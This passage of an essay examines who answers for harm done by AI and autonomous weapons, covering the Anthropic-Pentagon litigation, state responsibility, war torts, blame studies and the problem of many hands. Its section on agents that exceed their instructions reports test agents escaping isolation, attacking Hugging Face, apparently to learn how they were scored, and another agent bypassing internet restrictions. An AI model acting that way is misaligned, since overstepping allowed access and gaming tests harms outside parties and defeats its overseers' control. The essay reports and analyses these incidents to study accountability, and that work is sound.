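Both rulings still stood in late November. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling in Washington does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse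 thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Neither side has publicly softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic would not let the military use its software for battlefield management or weapons development. The restrictions he claimed are much broader than the two limits Judge Lin described.

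### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for letting developers set limits is that they may know things about a product that the buyer does not. A company that believes its model can't reliably tell a fighter from a civilian would be careless to sell it for choosing targets, even to a government that insisted. In one email, Amodei said that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before using it, so Anthropic is not the only one who can find faults. But buyers miss things, so an engineer who has seen a model fail still has a reason to speak up.

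The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because the worry is partly that Claude would work too well. Amodei thought the law had fallen behind the technology. He may be right, but a court or legislature would normally decide that. His stronger argument is that nobody has to help with something they think is wrong just because it is legal. Doctors, for example, may refuse to take part in lawful executions.

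On the other side, voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If a government gets its most important software from a few firms, their managers could have more say over a war than its legislators do. People who distrust this president may like Amodei's limits, but they might feel differently if another company refused to let its model help defend a country its owner disliked. Soldiers also need to know before a battle whether their equipment will work.

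Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on.

This objection is strongest against a company that might change its mind during an operation, and weaker against a limit agreed in writing before the sale, since a general can plan around a limit she knows about. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If that is true, one company's refusal is hardly a veto. If every capable supplier imposed the same limit, their refusals would come much closer to a veto, and the case for having elected officials decide would be much stronger.

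A contractual limit also doesn't settle who is to blame if the customer breaks it. If the Pentagon promised not to use a model in autonomous weapons but did, the officials who broke the promise would be mainly to blame. The developer would share the blame if it had learned what they were doing and kept sending new versions. If the government had forced it to supply the model, the developer would be more like Aristotle's man who obeys a tyrant, and people might pardon it for complying.

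### Agents that exceed their instructions

Limits on customers don't stop a system from going beyond what its own developer asked of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

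METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July.

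OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the case against it is that it tested them carelessly, not that it knowingly supplied a wrongdoer. A company that sets out to measure how well its agents can hack should expect some of them to try to hack something, even if it can't predict what. OpenAI had to make sure that its agents couldn't reach anyone else's computers, and be able to notice if they did. The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, which suggests that the monitoring was poor.

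OpenAI would owe Hugging Face an explanation even if its precautions had been good. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test and gained nothing from it. In English law, someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land may have to pay if it escapes and damages his neighbour's property, even if he took reasonable care. The rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1860s case about a reservoir that flooded a mine. Courts have kept the rule narrow and might not apply it to software, but its reasoning fits this case quite well.

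OpenAI agents also exceeded their instructions in a 2026 incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Patients have even less to do with AI testing than Hugging Face does, and most of them could not tell whether an agent had accessed their records. When an agent strays into a system like that, its developer should quickly tell the system's operators, before anyone knows whether the agent did any damage or who was at fault.

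By September, OpenAI could no longer say that such behaviour was a surprise. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. This failure seems to have done little harm, but it is harder to excuse than the first, just as the second Patriot shootdown was harder to excuse because the army already knew about the Tornado. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

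OpenAI acted as a careful developer should when it shelved the model, which cost it money and protected people who would never have known they were in danger. A developer that sold such a model to an army would at least have to pass on the test results. Under *Boyle*, a contractor that hides a known danger loses its protection. The officer who decides whether to let the agent near a weapon also needs those results, because she cannot sensibly limit its access without knowing that it ignores limits.

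## What does the state owe when no individual is guilty?

A state may have to answer for an attack even if no officer, engineer or executive involved in it is guilty of anything. Lawyers call this state responsibility. If an army's drone destroys a hospital, they ask whether the attack counts as the state's own act and whether it broke one of the state's obligations. Unlike in a criminal trial, they usually don't have to find anyone who meant to do wrong.

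### Whose act is it?

The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state, and an army is plainly an organ. This applies to everyone in the army, from a general to a supply clerk. Lawyers don't have to decide whether an autonomous weapon is a sort of soldier because, as Malik and colleagues point out, once a military command has fielded a system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the attack.

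In a war between states, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each side responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", even when they disobey orders. In 2005 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held Uganda responsible for killings and looting by its troops in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and considered it irrelevant whether they had exceeded their orders. It would be odd if a state were responsible for what a soldier did against orders but not for what a drone did by running its software.

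A state that gives drones to a militia is in a much better legal position. The militia is not one of its organs, so a court would ask how closely the state controlled the operation. In 1986 the same court found that the United States was not responsible for all the crimes of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed and equipped them and helped select their targets. Supplying the drones might break some other obligation, but the state would not automatically be responsible for the militia's killings.

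### Breach without a guilty mind

The Commission left intent out of its general definition of a wrongful act, so whether anyone has to be at fault depends on the particular obligation. For example, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Suppose three departments each reasonably believe that one of the others has done the review, and nobody does it. The state has broken Article 36 even though no official has committed a crime. Malik and colleagues note that no state has publicly disclosed such a review for an AI-driven cyber tool, though some may have carried out reviews in secret.

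Under Article 23 of the 2001 articles, an act isn't wrongful if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event made it impossible for the state to comply, as when a storm blows a military aircraft across a border. The article doesn't protect a state that assumed the risk, so a government whose drone crossed the same border because of a software fault might not be able to rely on it. A government that launches a weapon knowing that it can't fully predict what the weapon will do has arguably assumed the risk, much like the driver with epilepsy.

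The rules on attacks are less helpful to victims because many of those rules depend on what the attackers expected and what precautions were feasible. If an officer checked everything she could and had no reason to expect civilians, and the weapon still hit a wedding, there may have been no breach. In that case her government owes nothing, for much the same reason that she isn't guilty. State responsibility can therefore cover carelessness spread so thinly across an organisation that no court could convict anyone, but it doesn't cover a careful attack that goes wrong.

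### What follows from a breach

A state that has broken an obligation must stop the violation and, if circumstances require, guarantee that it won't happen again. This can require a lot when a network is faulty, because every copy has the same fault. Grounding the drone that hit the hospital achieves little if 500 others of the same type keep flying. A serious guarantee might mean withdrawing all of them until engineers have found the fault and tested the repair.

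The state must also make full reparation for the harm. This can take the form of restitution (restoring what was there before, such as by returning a looted painting), compensation, or what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an admission or a formal apology. Restitution is impossible when a child has been killed. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million, of which $225 million was for harm to people. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

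Uganda owed that money to the Congolese government. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), most writers and courts think the laws of war require a state to compensate the injured state but give individual victims no right to compensation. Kalshoven, in *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces*, argued that the diplomats who drafted an earlier version of Article 91 in 1907 meant to let individuals claim, but few courts have accepted this. This arrangement does not work in a civil war, where the government that should demand compensation may be the one that dropped the bomb. Victims then have to rely on human rights law.

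### War torts

A tort is a wrong for which the law makes someone pay damages, and it need not be a crime. If you carelessly knock over a neighbour's fence, you have to pay for the repair, but you don't go to prison. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would like international law to recognise a similar kind of wrong.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines autonomous weapons sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village or shooting down a passenger jet, though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks such disasters are inevitable and that nobody can "or should" be criminally liable for them. She proposes that the state pay instead. As she defines it in this paper, a war tort is a serious violation of the laws of war, and victims would not have to prove that anyone intended it.

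The state is a sensible choice of payer because it picked the weapon, can afford the damages and can change how it buys and tests the next one. The obvious alternative is to extend criminal law to cover somebody, perhaps by making carelessness enough for a war crime. Crootof warned in an early version of *War Torts* (2015) that legal patches of this kind could undermine the rules they are supposed to strengthen. A criminal court decides whether a person is guilty of a moral wrong. If an officer who misread a test report could be convicted of the same crime as one who ordered a massacre, a conviction for war crimes would mean less.

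Crootof compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when new machines injured people whom nobody had meant to hurt, and tort law grew to deal with those injuries. The comparison is good, although the early law was less generous than war torts would be. The Fatal Accidents Act of 1846, for example, required bereaved families to prove a wrongful act or neglect.

A later article, also titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), goes further. It argues that the laws of war have a "built-in accountability gap", since nobody is liable for harm that is lawful and unintended, however many civilians are hurt. Under its proposal, states would pay for harm to civilians from lawful as well as unlawful acts, and from ordinary as well as autonomous weapons. The family of the boy who died stealing copper from a carefully bombed barracks would receive some compensation.

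If states had to pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, an army could save money by using cruder artillery that killed more people. The wider version avoids this incentive, but it would cost far more, so governments are less likely to agree to it.

States have accepted liability without fault before, though not for war. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada claimed. But promising to pay for falling satellites costs states little because they hardly ever hit anyone. The same promise would cost far more in war, where armies use bombs all the time.

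### Finding a court

A right to compensation is of little use if no court will hear the claim. States normally have immunity in each other's courts for what their armed forces do. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi massacres and forced labour sue Germany in Italian courts.

Suing a state in its own courts is not much easier. In September 2009 an air strike ordered by a German colonel on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed dozens of civilians. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim by relatives, ruling that the German law on compensation for officials' mistakes did not cover military operations abroad. Germany had already voluntarily paid each family about $5,000.

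Governments could get round these problems by setting up a body to hear claims, even on a huge scale. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations created a commission that paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, mostly out of Iraq's oil revenue. However, Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council imposed the scheme on it. A country that had won, or that could veto the Council's decisions, would have to accept such a scheme voluntarily.

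Claimants would also need evidence. Villagers may be able to collect fragments of a drone, but the army they are suing has the records of what it detected and who launched it. Even a scheme that didn't require proof of fault would pay very few villagers if they had to prove everything else.

### A price for killing

An army that pays for the people it kills may also start to feel entitled to kill them. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents seem to have started thinking of lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

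This is a good reason not to let compensation replace criminal law. Crootof doesn't propose that, and an officer who deliberately bombed a house would still be a war criminal after his government had paid for it. The objection is weaker for lawful accidents, because the law currently requires no payment for them. It is hard to see how requiring payment would make officers more willing to risk such accidents, unless they now feel guilt that the payment would relieve.

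The size of the payment matters more. When the United States settled with Iran in 1996 over the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* had shot down with 290 people on board, it agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. If armies pay according to lost earnings, killing poor people costs them less than killing rich people, and that difference may affect their budget decisions. A flat sum would avoid this, but $5,000 a family would hardly change how anyone tests a weapon.

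### Paying without blame

Even a generous payment may not be what the victims wanted. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of knowing that a guilty party was condemned for the harm they suffered. If a state must pay however careful it was, paying doesn't condemn anyone. The general law of state responsibility doesn't provide much more condemnation. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft articles included "international crimes" of states, but the Commission removed them before it finished the articles.

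But when nobody deserves condemnation, a conviction would satisfy the family with a false account of who was to blame. A compensation scheme could still require the government to explain what happened and admit that its weapon killed their son.

The objection is stronger against the payments governments make now. The United States expressed regret over the *Vincennes* but did not accept legal responsibility, and armies often describe money for bereaved families as a gesture of sympathy. A family that receives this money may reasonably feel that the army has paid them to go away. If there is evidence of a crime, paying the family should not end the investigation.

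### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

States are already responsible for what their autonomous weapons do, but many want a treaty with more specific rules. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out the excuse that the software did it. The principle was probably easier for everyone to endorse because it doesn't settle which people are accountable, or whether they deserve blame or only owe an explanation.

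In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, the draft that the group discussed in March 2026 repeated the principle about machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". The coalition added that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. That is plausible for individual blame but too strong for states, since a government can explain an attack that none of its officers controlled and pay for the harm.

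This part of the draft seems to have survived the final week largely intact. On 3 September the Armenian delegate welcomed that a revised version still covered human responsibility and accountability, and a responsible human chain of command, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the following night. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to other diplomats a few days later. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his summary listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements, along with a requirement of control and human judgement, but did not mention compensation.

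The final text dropped other provisions that would have helped hold people accountable. In August, ICRC (2026) urged the group to keep a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text mentions none of these four. The text also leaves out the design and development of weapons, and refers only to the laws of war where earlier drafts covered all international law. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States, but still considers the text good enough to start negotiations.

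Losing traceability may be the most serious of these changes for victims. If a weapon keeps no record of what it detected or who set its limits, a government can sincerely accept responsibility for an attack and still be unable to explain it. The elements are not binding in any case. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye said that they created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control of weapons.

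### Two more years

The conference that was to decide what to do with the report met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Campaigners wanted this done within a year, according to a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots (Human Rights Watch 2026).

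Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding. Austria had told the other parties in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. The new mandate goes slightly further, since the group now has to write an instrument.

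Russia said in September that the existing laws of war fully apply to autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and that the weapons could make attacks less harmful. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty, and it sought flexibility in the wording on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

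Russia is right that law on the subject already exists, and a state that breaks it must make reparation. But if each government decides for itself what counts as control, it will be very hard for anyone else to show that a government had too little. Existing law also leaves the victims of careful attacks with nothing, although a new treaty would not necessarily change that. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions requires help for survivors, but places the main duty on the state where they live, not on the state that dropped the bombs.

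The ICRC regretted the outcome in November. Anews reported that it wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so the others could not outvote Russia and the United States.

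They could negotiate elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in one of its committees that called for negotiations. Governments dissatisfied with the convention's weak rules on landmines also negotiated outside it, and agreed on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in this way could be much stricter than anything the convention is likely to produce, but it wouldn't oblige Russia or the United States to pay anyone.

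## Whom do people blame when a machine kills?

Psychologists usually study blame for machines with vignettes, which are short invented stories about an accident or an attack. The pilot might be a person in one version and a computer program in another, with the rest of the story unchanged. Each participant reads one version and rates how much blame the pilot deserves, so a difference between the groups should be due to the change of pilot. These ratings may help predict how juries, voters and bereaved families will react to real attacks, even if some of those reactions are unfair.

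### A child in the blast zone

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, took their vignette from a film. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI program either launches the missile or cancels the strike. In the first of three experiments, 720 online participants said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated the blame from 0 to 100 and explained their answers.

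Many participants would not judge a machine at all. They wrote, for example, that it was "merely programmed" or had no moral compass. Of those who read about the AI program, 71 per cent accepted it as a target of blame. Only 49 per cent accepted the drone, perhaps because the word "drone" still suggests an aircraft that a person is flying.

The researchers excluded these objectors and analysed everyone else's answers. People blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike, and slightly less for launching it. Participants generally assigned more blame for cancelling than for launching. After adjusting for that difference, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. Similarly, 26 per cent thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15 per cent thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, the figures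 were 20 and 28 per cent.

These differences are small, but they appeared again in a second experiment with 549 people. At least 80 per cent of participants thought the agent ought to launch, whether it was a pilot, a drone or a program, so the differences don't seem to come from holding machines to a different standard.

Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains the gap. A pilot who launches is carrying out a decision his superiors approved, and one who cancels is defying them. People may not think of a machine as having superiors in the same way. To test this, they gave some pilots in the third experiment full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, compared with 8.5 points more for the pilot with full authority. This supports the explanation, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

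If the explanation is right, people give a soldier some credit for following an approved plan and give a machine much less. This is a problem for armies that rely on operators to stop doubtful strikes, because people may blame an operator more for cancelling a strike than for carrying it out. But most participants thought this strike was right, and they might well praise someone who refused to carry out a massacre.

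### General Smith's aircraft

Unlike Malle and colleagues, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked how much blame the commander deserved, as well as the pilot. Their study, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, used Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers. In their version, General Smith sends the aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombs the soldiers. The pilot is either Woods, "an experienced human pilot", or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

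The researchers analysed answers from 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were morally responsible for it. A separate question covered causal responsibility, so people who meant only that EMEX2 had caused the deaths could say so there.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large.) But they did not dismiss the idea that a machine could be responsible, although Sparrow had expected people to do so. EMEX2's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States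 and Germany, and roughly at it in Japan.

People held General Smith more responsible for the attack when he had sent the machine, EMEX2, than when he had sent the human pilot, Woods, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. This seems reasonable, since a general can expect an experienced pilot to know that bombing prisoners is a crime. When the researchers averaged the ratings for general and pilot, the result was about the same in both versions.

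Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher's claim that people will want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it. But they asked about responsibility, not punishment. A participant could rate the general's responsibility 6 out of 7 because he ought to explain the deaths, and still not want him in prison. Participants also could not rate the engineers or the manufacturer, who might have received much of the blame.

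### Did Jarvis know?

In criminal law, a guilty mind is roughly the knowledge or intention that makes a harmful act a crime. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people think a machine can have one. They used 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis uses a new fertiliser on a potato farm and it pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis knows about the pollution in half of the versions. Also in half, dry weather makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, while in the rest heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does. The researchers analysed answers from 513 Americans, who had each read one version.

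What Jarvis knew affected blame by far the most, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Participants attributed knowledge to all three about equally. They mostly rejected the idea that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, with little difference between the three. People sometimes say that a thermostat "knows" the temperature without meaning it literally, so Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as "had information", but participants did not prefer it for the robot.

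This is less surprising than it sounds, because the author had told readers whether Jarvis knew, and those who agreed were accepting what they were told. With a real drone, they would have to work out from its behaviour whether it knew anything.

The robot did get less blame than the employee or the company when people fell ill. Oddly, it also got less blame than a robot whose pollution had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people stop focusing on the robot and look for a human who is really responsible. The evidence that harm reduced the robot's blame is weak, because each version had only about 43 readers, and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. If the effect is real, it is a problem for training machines on people's complaints, since a machine would get milder criticism for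 a disaster than for a near miss.

### What makes a machine seem responsible

Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, reviewed 36 studies to find out what leads people to see a machine as a moral agent. Humanlike behaviour encourages this view, and the setting also affects it, including whether it is military and whether the stakes are high. The machine's appearance, the way researchers present it, and the participants' age and culture may matter too. The review concludes that people grant machines a "partial" moral agency. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, a 2025 study, gives some idea of how partial. A self-driving Tesla scored highest of the AI systems that participants rated, and they thought it about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

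Researchers developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency only recently, and few studies have used it, so the reviewers also relied on indirect signs such as blame. But if blame counts as evidence that people see a machine as a moral agent, it is circular to say that people blame the machine because they see it as one.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this by measuring the two separately. They gave 145 people brief reports of accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings. In one, a worker was repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod moving along the production line impaled his shoulder. Half of the reports each person read mentioned "an autonomous robot" without blaming the accident on anything in particular, and the other half mentioned "a machine".

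People blamed a system slightly more when it was called a robot than when it was called a machine, though only the name had changed. The difference was 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and people also thought the robots slightly more capable of things like self-control. A second experiment with 143 people found a difference of 0.35 points. A company that advertises its drone as autonomous may therefore be shifting a little blame onto the drone, whether or not it means to.

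### Does the machine take the blame off anyone?

Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that people who blame a machine still blame everyone else just as much, which would make blaming the machine fairly harmless. In their first experiment, participants also rated a manager who was directly responsible for safety, and the label changed how much they blamed him by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a third experiment, about a military robot involved in a civilian's death, people blamed the robot more if it was more sophisticated, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much in either case.

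People seem to blame makers too, at least in civilian cases. Dawtry and Callan cite a 2016 experiment on car crashes by Jamy Li and colleagues, in which participants blamed the manufacturer and the government more when the car was autonomous. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who believed that one can blame a machine blamed it about as much as its designer and its user, so they seem to have blamed the machine without excusing the humans.

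Kneer and Christen mention a laboratory experiment, published by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in 2022, in which people escaped punishment more easily if they delegated a task to a machine than to another person. By contrast, participants gave General Smith more of the responsibility when he sent the machine. The tasks were very different, and people may treat punishment differently from responsibility. It would help to repeat the General Smith experiment and ask participants to choose his punishment.

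Kneer and Christen nevertheless write that their participants partly exculpated the humans in command, which is a confusing way to describe their results. Participants held General Smith less responsible for EMEX2's bombing than they held Woods for the same bombing when he carried it out himself. So an officer who would otherwise drop the bomb himself could reduce his blame by sending a machine, but he could reduce it even more by sending a subordinate like Woods, as officers have always been able to do.

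Courts face a further problem, because they cannot make a machine pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the AI system. About 36 per cent of the jurors gave some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system cannot bear fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

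One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. On the second attempt, the juror raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, and cut the company's to 30. Few jurors reduced the company's share, but in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user.

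The result is not as bad as that number suggests. Many jurors increased everyone's share in proportion, which is roughly what American courts do when one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. Only 26 of 95 verdicts gave the victim or the user more than a proportional increase would have. The experiment had no group of jurors who never had the option of blaming the AI, so we cannot tell whether offering that option changed the final verdicts.

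None of these cases involved weapons, and a family asleep in a bombed house has done nothing a juror could fault. The user's position is more worrying, because in a military case the user would often be the operator, and Elish's work on moral crumple zones gives other reasons to expect operators to receive blame that belongs higher up. Nguyen and colleagues note the similarity.

People who blame a machine seem unlikely, then, to forgive its commander automatically, but a government might still persuade them to. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, who review experiments on machines as moral agents, note that people can use machines as a disguise when they deal with others. The narrator of the vignettes describes the machine neutrally, but after a real attack the first description may come from a ministry spokesman with good reason to say the system made the decision.

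### What the ratings cannot settle

Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, say that ordinary people will likely judge whether a machine's life-and-death decisions are acceptable. This is plausible as a prediction, because ordinary people sit on juries and elect the governments that buy weapons. If many of them think a drone can be responsible for a massacre, a defence lawyer will probably suggest that the drone was responsible, and a judge may need to explain to the jury why it is not a defendant.

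Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be mistaken to blame machines. But they add that blame is a social phenomenon, and that blaming machines would gain moral and legal significance if it became widespread. Widespread blame would certainly have consequences, but it could not make a drone blameworthy. Even if 80 per cent of participants blamed General Smith, we would still need to know what he had read about EMEX2 before he launched it to judge whether he was to blame.

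Vignettes usually leave out that sort of detail. Kneer and Christen's participants, for example, could not compare a general who studied the test results with one who threw them away. Readers of a vignette also know for certain that the soldiers were surrendering and that the bombing was the pilot's own decision, whereas investigators of a real attack may have only a damaged aircraft, incomplete records and two governments that contradict each other.

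Dawtry and Callan raise a related objection to stories in which a machine openly faces a moral dilemma. It is often unclear whether a real machine's choices contributed to an accident, and most injuries involving robots have happened in industry, through unsafe working practices, human error or mechanical faults. An experiment about a drone that weighs a child's life against a suicide bombing may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to a drone that mistook a bus for a truck.

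Some of the results may also be out of date. Malle and colleagues, Stuart and Kneer, and Kneer and Christen collected their answers before most people had much experience of AI. By June 2026 almost half of American adults had used a chatbot, according to Nguyen and colleagues. People who use a chatbot every day might find it easier to imagine blaming one, or harder if they have learned how little it understands. Among the mock jurors, those who thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel were hardly more likely than others to blame the AI in the story.

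The choice of participants is harder to excuse. Kneer and Christen acknowledge that all three of their samples came from rich, educated, industrialised democracies. These countries are more likely to launch an autonomous weapon than to be hit by one. Someone in Ohio who gives General Smith 5 out of 7 has lost nobody in the attack. Villagers who live with the threat of drone strikes might give very different answers, and might also want to rate the government that sent him.

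## How should the blame for one strike be divided?

The stories psychologists write about autonomous weapons seldom have more than two or three suspects, such as General Smith and his pilot. A real air strike has many more. Analysts study pictures of a building, clerks keep its file, programmers write the software that displays the file, lawyers and officers approve the target, and a crew fires the missile. If the building was a school, each of them may be right to say that the result depended mostly on other people.

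The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for what happens. Blaming whoever is in charge may mean blaming a minister who had never heard of the building. Blaming the whole department means giving the clerk who lost the file the same blame as the clerk who spent all week looking for it. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately. An official is responsible if she contributed to the outcome and was not acting under compulsion or in excusable ignorance, even if she was not the only cause or the main one.

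This allows any number of people to be to blame for one strike, but it doesn't tell us how to compare them.

### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to quantify the comparison, starting with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of his supporters made the difference, because he would have lost if any one of them had switched. If he wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused the victory.

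They solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one person. If the smallest number of such changes is k, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1. Anyone who did not contribute to the outcome has a degree of 0.

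Suppose an army's target list identifies a building as a barracks, but it is now a school. An analyst compares the file with recent pictures, a program searches for signs of civilian use, and an officer reads the final list. Any of the three could flag the error, but none does, and a missile kills the pupils.

How responsible each of them is depends on the army's rule for cancelling a strike. If one flag is enough, any one check could have saved the school by itself, so k is 0 and each degree is 1. If the army requires two flags, a flag from one check would have made no difference without a flag from another, so k is 1 and each degree is 1/2. If it requires all three, k is 2 and each degree is 1/3.

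| Flags needed to stop the strike | k | Degree of each check | Sum of the three degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

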